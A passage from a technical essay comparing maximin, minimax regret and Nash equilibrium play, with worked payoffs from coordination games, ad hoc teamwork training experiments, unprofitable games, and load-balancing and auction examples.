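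Treutlein and colleagues showed that Other-Play can still leave strangers unable to coordinate. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice, and match the first time. They can match again by both staying or both switching. Neither plan depends on labels, and each earns the full score if both players follow it, so Other-Play doesn't favor either, and separate training runs may end up with different plans. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain the gap of more than 8 points that Other-Play on its own left in Hanabi. They also proved that a shared rule for breaking ties solves the problem. But such a rule is itself an arbitrary convention, and strangers have had no chance to agree on one beforehand.

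### When the players prefer different options

Unlike the players in the lever game, who want the same thing, the couple in the Battle of the Sexes want to see a film together but disagree about which one. If they go to the same film, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different films, both get 0. The wife's maximin strategy is to go to her favourite with probability 1/3, which guarantees her an expected payoff of 2/3.

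If the husband gives way and goes to her favourite, she still turns up only a third of the time. She loses an average of 4/3, and he averages 1/3 instead of 1.

Two maximin players do only a little better. Each goes to the other's favourite two times in three, so they meet only four times in nine. Each averages 2/3, for a total of 4/3 out of a possible 3. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two times in three and also averages 2/3. The maximin and mixed-equilibrium payoffs are often equal in two-by-two games.

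Maximin is a best reply for the wife only if she thinks the chance that her husband goes to her favourite is exactly one in three. If she thinks the chance is higher, she does better by going to her favourite, and if she thinks it is lower, by going to his. At even odds, for example, going to her favourite gives her an average payoff of 1.

### The minimum-effort game

With more than two players, one agent's caution can cost the others far more than it costs the agent. The standard example comes from an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7, and each person earned, in dollars,

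0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each person gets $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70. A person who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium, whatever the level, because anyone who does more than the rest wastes the extra effort, and anyone who does one unit less saves $0.10 and loses $0.20. Whatever effort a player chooses, the worst case is that somebody else chooses 1, so the maximin choice is 1, which guarantees $0.70.

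Suppose that in a group of fifteen, fourteen people choose 7. If the last member also chooses 7, the group earns $19.50. If the last member plays maximin, that player gets $0.70, the others get $0.10 each, and the total falls to $2.10. The maximin player loses $0.60, about 3 percent of the group's $17.40 loss. If all fifteen had played maximin, they would have earned $10.50, five times as much as when only one does. The maximin player's loss is $0.60 in a group of any size, but the group's loss grows by $1.20 with each additional member.

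Caution is also easier to justify in a large group. A player who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 if everyone else chooses 7 and loses $0.60 if anyone else chooses 1, so the break-even probability that all the others choose 7 is one half. A single partner therefore has to be only 50 percent likely to choose 7, but fourteen partners who decide independently between 7 and 1 each have to be about 95 percent likely to choose 7.

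In the first round, about a third of the subjects chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. By the tenth round, nearly three quarters were choosing 1, and the lowest effort in every group was 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7, which is consistent with a player in a pair needing much less confidence that everyone else will choose 7.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes such patterns to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will do. He argues that the traditional ways of ranking equilibria don't explain them and that ideas from evolutionary biology fit better. The payoffs suggest why, since low effort would spread if people copied whoever did best. A player who chooses 1 while everyone else chooses 7 earns $0.70 and the others earn $0.10. A player who chooses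 7 while everyone else chooses 1 earns the least, so nobody would copy that choice.

In later minimum-effort experiments with groups of two and three, Goeree and Holt found that subjects chose lower efforts when effort cost more, even though the set of equilibria stayed the same. The break-even rule predicts this, because the probability a player needs is the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of a unit of the group minimum. That probability is 0.10/0.20, or one half, in van Huyck and colleagues' game, and it would be one quarter if effort cost half as much. Some later experimenters concluded that coordination failure is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The collapse to 1 is therefore best understood as a result about large groups with costly effort and no chance to talk.

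### Maximin and minimax regret

An agent that doesn't know its partner can use minimax regret instead of maximin. For each strategy, it works out how much of its own payoff it could lose, at most, by not playing the best reply to its partner. It then picks the strategy for which this loss is smallest. In the Battle of the Sexes, the wife would go to her favourite film with probability 2/3. Her largest possible loss is then 2/3, half of what it is under maximin, but her guaranteed payoff is also halved.

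| Game | Rule | Choice | Guaranteed payoff | Largest private loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Maximin | Own favourite 1/3 of the time | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Minimax regret | Own favourite 2/3 of the time | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Minimum effort | Maximin | Effort 1 | $0.70 | $0.60 |
| Minimum effort | Minimax regret | Effort 4 | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Ten levers, one paying 0.9 | Maximin | Tenth lever 11% of the time | 0.099 | 0.90 |
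| Ten levers, one paying 0.9 | Minimax regret | Tenth lever 1% of the time | 0.010 | 0.89 |

In the minimum-effort game, the change of rule also helps everyone else. If one member of the group of fifteen chooses 4 instead of 1 while the rest choose 7, the group loses $8.70 rather than $17.40.

In the lever game, worst-case play achieves almost nothing. Maximin and minimax regret both allow for a partner who might pull any lever, and no strategy does well against all ten possibilities. Minimax regret also steers the agent away from the one lever that strangers could agree on, because that lever pays 0.9 and missing it causes less regret than missing one that pays 1.0. To do better, the agent needs to consider a smaller set of possible partners.

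### Training against a list of partners

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working with partners an agent has never met. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tried both maximin utility and minimax regret on this problem, taking the worst case over a set of training partners. As the agent learns, maximin utility shifts training towards the partners with whom it scores lowest, while minimax regret shifts training towards those with whom it falls furthest short of the best possible score.

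Maximin training and regret training differ most when the set of partners includes a hopeless one, with whom nobody can score. Maximin training could end up using only that partner, and the agent would learn nothing. Regret training avoids this because every strategy has zero regret with the hopeless partner, but it has to estimate the best reply to every partner, which takes a lot of computing. Villin and colleagues avoid the hopeless-partner problem in maximin training by assuming that the agent's choices make some difference with every partner.

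The first test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Scores are totals over the three rounds. The nine training partners included an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and several that responded to what the agent did. The new partners were 512 randomised variants of these nine.

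| Training | Average, training partners | Average, new partners | Lowest score, new partners | Largest private loss, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Even mix of partners | 8.54 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The maximin agent's lowest score is 3, the result of three rounds of mutual defection. Its largest private loss, 9, would occur against a copy of itself, because both would defect throughout and score 3 each when they could have scored 12. The regret agent's lowest score is slightly lower, at 2.78, but its largest loss is less than half the maximin agent's. That looks like a very good tradeoff for a designer who expects some cooperative partners.

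The maximin agent also never learned how to respond to cooperation, because the training algorithm stopped pairing it with anyone but its worst case, the unconditional defector. Villin and colleagues suggest that another strategy might have the same guarantee and a smaller largest loss. That can't happen if the agent may meet its own copy, because to score 3 against an unconditional defector it has to defect for as long as its partner does, so two copies would still defect throughout.

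The agent could do better with other partners, though. Constant defection earns 7 against a partner that cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. If the agent cooperated in the second round whenever its partner had cooperated in the first, and defected otherwise, it would earn 10 against that partner and still be sure of at least 3 against anyone.

The maximin agent also had the highest average with new partners. One likely reason is that randomised partners sometimes cooperate no matter what the agent does, which rewards defection.

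Villin and colleagues prove that the guarantee carries over to new partners who behave similarly to the training partners, but is reduced by an amount that grows with the square of the number of rounds. For the distance, payoffs and three rounds they used here, the reduction is 11.25, which is more than the guarantee of 3. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in this game, although the measured floor did hold.

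Their second test used a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver tomato soup, for 20 points a delivery. They trained the partners beforehand in small groups, giving them different levels of concern for others and aversion to risk. The table gives scores averaged over two kitchens and three training runs.

| Training | Average, training partners | Lowest, training partners | Average, new partners | Lowest, new partners | Largest private loss, new partners |
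|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Even mix of partners | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In these games, maximin had the highest average scores as well as the highest worst-case scores. This is surprising, because training on an even mix of partners directly optimizes the average over those partners and should have scored highest on it. The even-mix agents had probably not finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners speeds up learning, as a curriculum does, and that their estimates of the best replies may have been too rough for the regret rule to work well. The scores are good evidence that training with difficult partners helps, but weaker evidence that maximin is the better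 objective.

The maximin agent's worst-case score also depended heavily on whether it had trained with its partner. It averaged at least 225 with each of its ten training partners, but only 66 with the worst new one.

### Leaving incompetent partners out of the worst case

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) generates new teammates throughout training instead of starting with a fixed set. It alternates between training a teammate to maximize the agent's private loss and training the agent with all the teammates generated so far.

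Without some restriction, the first step can produce useless teammates. In one of their examples, a teammate can choose X, which pays the team 5 whatever the agent does, or Y, which pays 1 or 0 depending on the agent's choice. The agent can have no regret against X, so a teammate that maximises the agent's regret picks Y, and the team gets at most 1 instead of 5.

Wang and colleagues therefore want teammates to be competent, meaning that they reach a decent score with their ideal partner. A simple version of the method credits the teammate for this score, with a weight of λ (lambda). Wang and colleagues prove that a weight of 1 puts the score at least halfway between the lowest score a teammate could force on the agent and the highest possible score, and that a weight of 9 puts it at least 90 percent of the way up.

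This still allows a teammate to work perfectly with its ideal partner but wreck the task as soon as the agent does anything the ideal partner wouldn't, which Wang and colleagues call sabotage. To discourage it, they also reward the teammate for remaining useful in the situations it reaches with the agent. They tested the change in a game of up to five rounds in which either player could end the game, with a penalty for both. Teammates trained only to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to end it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did.

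Some loss can be unavoidable even with competent teammates. Suppose two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible teammate always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second. Both are competent, but no strategy suits both, and an agent that can't tell them apart does best by tossing a coin. This is why ROTATE trains the agent on an even mix of past teammates. If it always trained the agent with the worst one, the agent could get stuck on a conflict it can't resolve.

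Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods on a foraging game and five kitchens from *Overcooked*. They paired each agent with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates per task and measured its score as a share of what the best reply would have earned. ROTATE had the highest average on five of the six tasks. Minimax Return, the plainest form of worst-case training among the other methods, generates teammates that make the agent's score as low as possible. Minimax Return had the highest average on the remaining task, a kitchen where each cook can make soup alone. It scored lowest of the seven methods in the foraging game and in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish without the other.

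Villin and colleagues found that maximin training did best in a similar cooking game, but the results differ because of who could be the worst partner. Their partners had all learned to cook for rewards of their own, so even the worst one was trying to make soup. Minimax Return can produce a teammate that refuses to do its part, and an agent that trains with such teammates rarely learns that cooperation is worthwhile.

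The teammates in Wang and colleagues' evaluation were also all competent, so their results fairly test how well an agent works with willing strangers. They don't measure how much ROTATE loses against a hostile one.

The best weight on competence also varied. In the foraging game, agents did better with new teammates as the weight rose. In one of the kitchens, a moderate weight worked best, and agents trained with the most cooperative teammates did worse with new ones.

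## Games in which maximin matches or beats Nash equilibrium

The losses measured so far compare maximin with the best reply to a known counterpart, or with full cooperation. An agent that doesn't know its counterpart often can't find the best reply, and the standard advice in game theory is to play a Nash equilibrium strategy instead. Maximin compares much better with equilibrium play. In some games its guaranteed payoff equals the equilibrium payoff, and in others two maximin players both earn more than two equilibrium players would.

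### Unprofitable games

Harsanyi discussed this game in 1964:

| | Column player: x | Column player: y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row player: y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In every cell, one of the players would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed. The row player chooses x with probability 4/5, the column player chooses x with probability 1/2, and their expected payoffs are 3/2 and 8/5, respectively.

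The row player's maximin strategy is to choose x one time in four, which averages 3/2 whatever the column player does. The column player's maximin strategy is to choose x two times in five, which averages 8/5 whatever the row player does. Each player can therefore guarantee its equilibrium payoff. The equilibrium strategies guarantee less. For example, if the row player plays its equilibrium strategy and the column player always chooses y, the row player averages only 0.4.

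Harsanyi called such games unprofitable and argued that rational players should use maximin in them. According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, Aumann and Maschler (1972) also leaned toward maximin in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*. Aumann went further in 1985, writing of such cases that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". In his example, the equilibrium and maximin both give each player 3, but the equilibrium strategies guarantee only 2.

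Maximin is safe, but either player can do better by departing from it if they expect the other to use it. In Harsanyi's game, a column player who expects the row player to use maximin can average 3.25 instead of 8/5 by always choosing x, but gets only 1 if the row player anticipates this and also chooses x. The equilibrium is risky, but neither player gains by departing from it alone.

In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had subjects play two such games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. The results supported Aumann's doubts about equilibrium play, but subjects didn't turn to maximin instead. Neither rule accounted for more than 53 percent of choices in either game, and subjects still hadn't settled on one by the end of the experiment. The two rules' relative performance depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was.

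Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had people play against a computer that played its equilibrium strategy. In their unprofitable game, more people's choices fitted the maximin strategy than the equilibrium one. Both strategies earn the same on average against such a computer. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, subjects chose their probabilities directly, and their play was far from both strategies. A model in which people usually but not always choose the better action predicted their average choices well.

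### When the guarantee equals an equilibrium payoff

Tennenholtz proved that an agent's maximin guarantee equals its expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium in a large family of games with two players and two actions each. The result applies when the agent's maximin strategy mixes both actions and the game is generic and non-reducible. In a generic game, a player's two actions never give it the same payoff against the same action of the other player. In a non-reducible game, neither player has an action that is always at least as good as its other one and sometimes better.

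For the proof, let the agent's payoffs against Left and Right be a and b if it plays Top, and c and d if it plays Bottom. Neither action dominates the other, so Top is better against one column and Bottom against the other. Some mix of the columns therefore makes them equally good. If q is the probability of Left in that mix, then

qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d, so q = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

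The same reasoning gives a mix for the agent that leaves the counterpart indifferent, and the two mixes form an equilibrium.

Now suppose the agent looks for its maximin strategy and plays Top with probability p. Its average changes with p against either column, because the game is generic. The lower of the two averages can therefore peak at a p strictly between 0 and 1 only where they are equal:

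pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d, so p = (d − c) / (a − b − c + d).

Substituting q into the equilibrium payoff and p into the guarantee gives the same number, (ad − bc) / (a − b − c + d). In Harsanyi's game, that is 6/4 for the row player.

In these games, the maximin mix gives the agent the same payoff against any strategy the counterpart plays, including the counterpart's equilibrium mix. That equilibrium mix gives the agent the same payoff whatever the agent plays, including maximin. When the agent plays maximin against it, the agent's payoff is therefore both its maximin payoff and its equilibrium payoff, so the two are equal.

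The theorem explains why the wife in the Battle of the Sexes gets 2/3 from both maximin and the mixed equilibrium. But every equilibrium gives a player at least its security level, so the equilibrium that maximin matches is always the player's worst one. The wife would get 2 or 1 in the other two equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a similar result for larger games in which payoffs depend on which options the players choose but not on who chose which, provided the game has an equilibrium that uses every option. The lever game is one of these games, and maximin matches an equilibrium with a payoff of 0.099 there, while another equilibrium gives 1.

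The equality can fail if the maximin strategy is a single action. Tennenholtz's counterexample is this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

The row player's maximin strategy is Bottom, which guarantees 50, while its payoff in the only equilibrium is 52. The small gap depends on this game's particular payoffs. If Bottom gave 99 against Left instead of 60, the equilibrium payoff would rise to about 94.5 and the guarantee would still be 50.

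The row player loses nothing by choosing Bottom against an equilibrium player, whose mix makes Top and Bottom each earn 52. If both players use maximin, the row player averages about 55.5 and the column player averages 150, its equilibrium payoff. The counterexample shows that the maximin guarantee can be lower than the equilibrium payoff, but the maximin player's actual payoff isn't lower in either matchup. Tennenholtz went on to bound the shortfall in the guarantee for load balancing and auctions with many players.

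### When two maximin players earn more

Hargreaves Heap and Seven start from an old argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who held that firms must behave as if they maximised profit or competition will drive them out. If that is right, players who use maximin in games that aren't zero-sum should lose ground to players who use equilibrium strategies. Their first counterexample is a symmetric game with three actions:

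| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. The maximin strategy never uses x, chooses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, and guarantees 5.5. The agent's average payoffs are:

| | Counterpart plays equilibrium | Counterpart plays maximin |
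|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays equilibrium** | 5.75 | 5.625 |
| **Agent plays maximin** | 5.75 | 6.125 |

Hargreaves Heap and Seven check four conditions, two of which are enough for maximin players to earn more overall if both types meet their own kind equally often. The first is that two maximin players do better together than two equilibrium players (6.125 against 5.75). The second is that when the types meet, the maximin player does at least as well as the equilibrium player (5.75 against 5.625).

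The other two conditions concern invasion, where a few players of one type enter a population of the other. A maximin player does better against maximin than an equilibrium player does (6.125 versus 5.625), so equilibrium players can't invade a maximin population. The two types do equally well against an equilibrium player (5.75 each). Maximin players can invade an equilibrium population because they do as well as the majority against equilibrium players and better against each other. If players meet at random, maximin players earn more on average at every mix of the two types.

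This leaves out every other type of player. Someone who always chose y would average 7.625 against maximin players, more than maximin players earn from each other, and would spread among them. Maximin survives in this game only against the rival that Hargreaves Heap and Seven chose, which is equilibrium play. That choice is reasonable, since the received view recommends equilibrium play, but a designer has to consider counterparts who learn.

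Their second game allows for such a counterpart. The payoffs are ranks from 1 to 9, which say only which outcomes a player prefers and not by how much. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only the agent's payoffs. The counterpart's payoff is what the agent would get if the two swapped actions:

| | Counterpart plays x | Counterpart plays y | Counterpart plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
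| **Agent plays y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **Agent plays z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The only equilibrium without randomising is for both players to choose y, which gives them 5 each. A maximin player chooses z, whose worst outcome is 4, and two maximin players get 6 each. The best reply to a maximin player is x, which gets 7, but the maximin player then gets more, 8.

The result depends on excluding mixed strategies, which is natural when payoffs are ranks because an average of ranks means little. If the payoffs were measured amounts, it would also be an equilibrium for both players to choose z with probability 7/8 and x with probability 1/8, and each would average 6.25. The maximin strategy would become an even mix of y and z, and two players using it would average only 4.5 each. The first game is better evidence because its comparison already allows for mixed strategies.

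### How special these games are

In a game with two players and two actions each, players who both use maximin strategies cannot both earn more than they would in every equilibrium. Suppose they did. Each would then earn more than its security level, since no equilibrium pays less than that. Let Left be the column that pays the row player more when it plays its maximin strategy, and let Top be the row that pays the column player more when it plays its own. The row player's worst case is then Right. Against Right, Top must pay the row player at least as much as Bottom does; otherwise the row player could raise its guarantee by playing Bottom more often. By the same reasoning, Left pays the column player at least as much as Right does against Bottom.

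If neither player wants to leave Top and Left, that cell is an equilibrium and pays both at least as much as maximin does. If the row player prefers to switch to Bottom, then Bottom and Left form an equilibrium in which the row player gets its highest payoff against Left, which is at least what it gets under maximin. The same argument applies if the column player wants to switch. Each case contradicts the assumption.

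In Hargreaves Heap and Seven's version of Chicken, two maximin players get 2 each, more than the 4/3 each they would get in the mixed equilibrium. But the game has two other equilibria, and in each of them one player gets 4.

A third action for one player is enough to remove the barrier, as this game shows:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

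The row player's maximin strategy is to play T with probability 1/3, and the column player's is to play L. Each then gets an expected payoff of 7/3, compared with 3/2 for the row player and 2 for the column player in the only equilibrium.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that maximin's advantage in such games almost always survives small changes to the payoffs. They treat a game of a given size as a point in space, with one coordinate for each payoff. Games in which a maximin pair strictly beats every equilibrium fill a region with positive volume exactly when both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. Except for a set with zero volume, every game in this region keeps the same ranking when its payoffs change slightly. The region where some equilibrium strictly beats every maximin pair also has positive volume whenever both players have at least two actions.

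Positive volume says nothing about how large either region is. For a sense of frequency, Hargreaves Heap and Seven counted the symmetric games with three actions in which each player ranks the nine outcomes from 1 to 9 without ties. There are 60,480 once games that differ only in the names of the actions count as one, and about 93 percent have at least one equilibrium without randomising. These are the shares among them:

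| Games counted | Maximin strictly better for both | Some equilibrium strictly better for both |
|---|---|---|
| One equilibrium | 3.86% | 23.42% |
| Two equilibria | 0.92% | 70.22% |
| Three equilibria | 0% | 75.69% |
| All with an equilibrium | 1.83% | 54.25% |

In the remaining 72.72 percent of games with one equilibrium, the two rules pick the same outcome. When the rules differ in games with one equilibrium, equilibrium is better for both players about six times as often as maximin is, though Hargreaves Heap and Seven are right that neither rule dominates overall. With several equilibria, the comparison makes equilibrium look better than it is, because the players have to agree on which one to play. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's larger games, players who choose at random between the two equilibria average 1.75, less than the 2 that maximin guarantees.

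The ranking of maximin and Nash equilibrium can also change without changing anyone's incentives. A bonus that depends only on the counterpart's action can't affect which of an agent's own actions is better. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use such bonuses to lower the payoff of two maximin players from 6 to 5 in one game, while the equilibrium payoff stays at 5.25 and the guarantee at 4. They prove that, for any equilibrium in any finite two-player game, suitable bonuses can make maximin guarantee that equilibrium's payoff.

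### Equilibrium is not cooperation

Maximin can do as well as equilibrium play in these games, but equilibrium play often forgoes much of the available surplus. The table compares both with the highest total surplus. The last column gives the joint surplus lost when one player uses maximin and the other plays its part in the outcome with that highest total. For the ranked game, this column treats ranks as quantities and excludes randomising.

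| Game | Total, two equilibrium players | Total, two maximin players | Highest total | Joint surplus forgone, one maximin player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's game, row player cautious | 3.1 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Harsanyi's game, column player cautious | 3.1 | 3.1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| First three-action game | 11.5 | 12.25 | 16 | 1.88 |
| Ranked game, counterpart plays x | 10 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Game with T and B, row player cautious | 3.5 | 4.67 | 6 | 1.33 |

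In Harsanyi's game, the players could also toss a coin together and choose the (3, 1) cell on heads and the (1, 4) cell on tails. They would average 2 and 2.5, so both would get more than the payoffs at which maximin seemed to lose them nothing. Unlike maximin, this requires a way to coordinate and a reason to trust each other.

The ranked game is the most favourable to maximin. Against a counterpart who plays x, the maximin action z gives the agent 8 and the counterpart 7, which is the full 15. The agent's best reply, y, gives it 9 and the counterpart 2, for a total of 11. Maximin therefore loses the agent 1 without reducing the joint payoff, while the best reply reduces the joint payoff by 4. Maximin also produces a higher total than the best reply in the first three-action game. Against a counterpart who plays y, the total is 14.1 under maximin and 13 under the agent's best reply, x.

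Hargreaves Heap and Seven's economic examples show when assuming the worst leads an agent to act as a cooperator would. In one, two players choose how much to spend on protecting a shared system, which is safe if either player's measure works. In equilibrium, each player spends too little because they rely on the other. A maximin player assumes the other will do nothing and spends more. When the value of protection is half the parameter that sets its cost, two maximin players reach the highest possible total payoff.

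In another example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A maximin firm assumes that its rival will produce at full capacity, so it holds back its own output. Suppose the price is 2 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm can make at most half a unit, two maximin firms earn 0.125 each, against 0.111 in equilibrium. Together they earn as much as a monopolist would, which is the whole surplus available to the firms, though their customers pay higher prices. If capacity rises to a full unit, each maximin firm assumes that its rival's output will push the price down to cost, so both produce nothing and earn nothing.

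In the third example, two players each divide one unit of resources between arms and production. They share what they produce in proportion to their arms, or equally if neither has any. Equilibrium players each put 0.5 into arms and end up with 0.5. Maximin players each put in about 0.41 and end up with about 0.59. If neither armed, each would have 1. Against a counterpart who doesn't arm, a maximin player still puts about 0.41 into arms and takes all of the output, about 1.59, leaving the counterpart with nothing.

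## Load balancing and routing, and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how far equilibrium play can fall short of the highest total payoff, which agents could reach by cooperating. An agent that plays maximin can get even less than it would in equilibrium. To measure this loss, Tennenholtz proposed the competitive safety ratio, which is an agent's payoff in its worst equilibrium divided by the payoff it can guarantee itself. If the ratio is 9/8, for example, the agent can guarantee itself 8/9 of its payoff in that equilibrium.

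### Multiplying the two ratios

Suppose that all n players receive the same payoff in the worst equilibrium, so that its total is n times what the agent gets. The equilibrium payoff then cancels when the two ratios are multiplied:

(highest total / equilibrium total) × (equilibrium payoff / guarantee) = (highest total / n) / guarantee.

The product of the price of anarchy and the safety ratio compares an equal share of the best outcome with the agent's guarantee. If the price of anarchy is 2 and the safety ratio is 1.5, the agent is sure of at least a third of that share. This interpretation requires the players to have equal equilibrium payoffs.

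The bound covers only the agent's own payoff. In the main stag hunt, the price of anarchy is 2.5, and the safety ratio is 1 because the worst equilibrium and maximin both give the agent 2. Their product correctly puts the agent's payoff at 2 out of a possible 5, but it does not reflect that a stag-hunting partner's payoff would drop from 5 to −5.

The bound can also greatly overstate the agent's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the guarantee is 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, the product is 3, but a maximin agent gets 5 from an unconditional cooperator. In the variant of Tennenholtz's counterexample where Bottom yields 99 against Left, the safety ratio is about 1.89, but a maximin agent loses nothing against an equilibrium player.

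### Two users and two links

Tennenholtz's main example is load balancing, in which two users choose between two communication links that slow down when shared. A user alone on the fast link gets 1, and a user alone on the slow link gets, say, 0.8. If both choose the same link, each gets half that link's value.

| | Counterpart: fast link | Counterpart: slow link |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: fast link** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.8 |
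| **Agent: slow link** | 0.8, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The maximin strategy is to use the fast link with probability 4/9, which earns 0.667 whichever link the counterpart uses. In the mixed equilibrium, each user uses the fast link with probability 2/3 and also averages 0.667, as the theorem on games with two actions each implies. The safety ratio is therefore 1.

If the two users take different links, they get 1.8 between them, or 0.9 on average. The price of anarchy is 1.8/1.333, or 1.35, and the maximin agent gets 26 percent less than an equal share of the best total. The bound is exact here because the agent earns exactly its guaranteed payoff against every counterpart. The loss falls from 33 percent to 25 percent as the slow link's value rises from 0.5 to 1, the range Tennenholtz considers.

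Against a counterpart that has settled on the slow link, the agent could have taken the fast one and earned 1, so its private loss is 0.333. The counterpart's average falls from 0.8 to 0.578, and the joint loss is 0.556. If the counterpart has settled on the fast link, the private loss is 0.133 and the joint loss is 0.356. Most of this loss comes from collisions, which also leave a link empty. Tennenholtz points out that if the users played repeatedly, a mediator could direct them to better outcomes, for example by having them take turns on the fast link.

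### Many users

With many users, collisions are unavoidable but no longer wasteful. Suppose that n users share the two links and that the users of each link divide its value equally. The total is then 1.8, the maximum, whenever both links have at least one user. In equilibrium, about 5/9 of the users take the fast link and everyone gets about 1.8/n, so the price of anarchy is practically 1. One agent's choice of link changes how the total is divided but doesn't reduce it, so practically no joint surplus is lost.

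Tennenholtz has the agent keep the mix that is best against a single rival. If the slow link is worth α (alpha) and a fraction β (beta) of the other users are on it, the agent earns, when n is large, about

[α / (1 + α)] × 1 / [β(1 − β)] × 1/n.

The product β(1 − β) is largest, at one quarter, when the others split evenly. The worst case is therefore 4α/(1 + α) divided by n. The equilibrium payoff is at most (1 + α)/n, so the safety ratio is at most

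(1 + α)² / 4α.

For α = 0.8 this is 1.0125, so the agent can lose only about 1.2 percent, compared with 26 percent with two users. For α = 0.5, the lowest value in his main setting, it is 9/8.

The ratio would grow without limit as the slower link got slower, so Tennenholtz changes the strategy when α is below 1/3. The agent then always takes the fast link, which gives it at least 1/n even if everybody else joins it, and the ratio is 1 + α. Both strategies give 4/3 at α = 1/3, and 4/3 is the bound for two links of any speed. With more links, his bound is the average speed multiplied by the average of 1/speed, which is 1.09 for links of speed 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A cruder bound, the average speed divided by the lowest speed, gives 1.53 for the same links.

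These constants come from Tennenholtz's strategy, and a simple change to it removes them. If the agent picks each link with probability proportional to the link's speed, it earns at least (1 + α)/(n + 1) however the others split, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The safety ratio is then at most (n + 1)/n, which is 1.01 for a hundred users and tends to 1 as n grows. The same argument works for any number of links and any speeds. With many users, the guaranteed payoff is therefore almost as high as the equilibrium payoff.

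The next table shows what both strategies earn when α is 0.8, in multiples of 1/n. An equal share of the total is 1.80.

| Others on the slow link | Tennenholtz's mix | Proportional mix | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.94 | 4.17 | 8.00 |
| 44% (equilibrium) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 4.94 | 5.95 | 10.00 |

When the others crowd onto one link, both mixes earn several times their guarantee, because the agent sometimes picks the uncrowded link. An agent that knew the split would also gain the most in this case. The safety ratio is close to 1 in every row because it depends only on the worst row.

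### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose n bidders each privately value the item at an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids (1 − 1/n)v. It wins if all the others have lower values, which happens with probability vⁿ⁻¹, and its surplus is then v/n.

Tennenholtz assumes that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them, so the worst case is that every rival bids its full value. A bid of b then wins with probability b to the power n − 1 and leaves a profit of v − b. The best bid is (1 − 1/n)v, the same as in equilibrium. The guaranteed payoff is smaller than the equilibrium payoff by a factor of

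(n / (n − 1)) to the power n − 1,

which is 2 for two bidders and 2.58 for ten, and approaches e, about 2.72, as the number of bidders grows.

An agent that bids this way is itself an equilibrium bidder, so it loses nothing against other equilibrium bidders. The factor e reflects only how much worse off the agent would be if its rivals gave up all their profit to outbid it. If the seller's revenue counts, no total surplus is lost either, because the item goes to the bidder who values it most.

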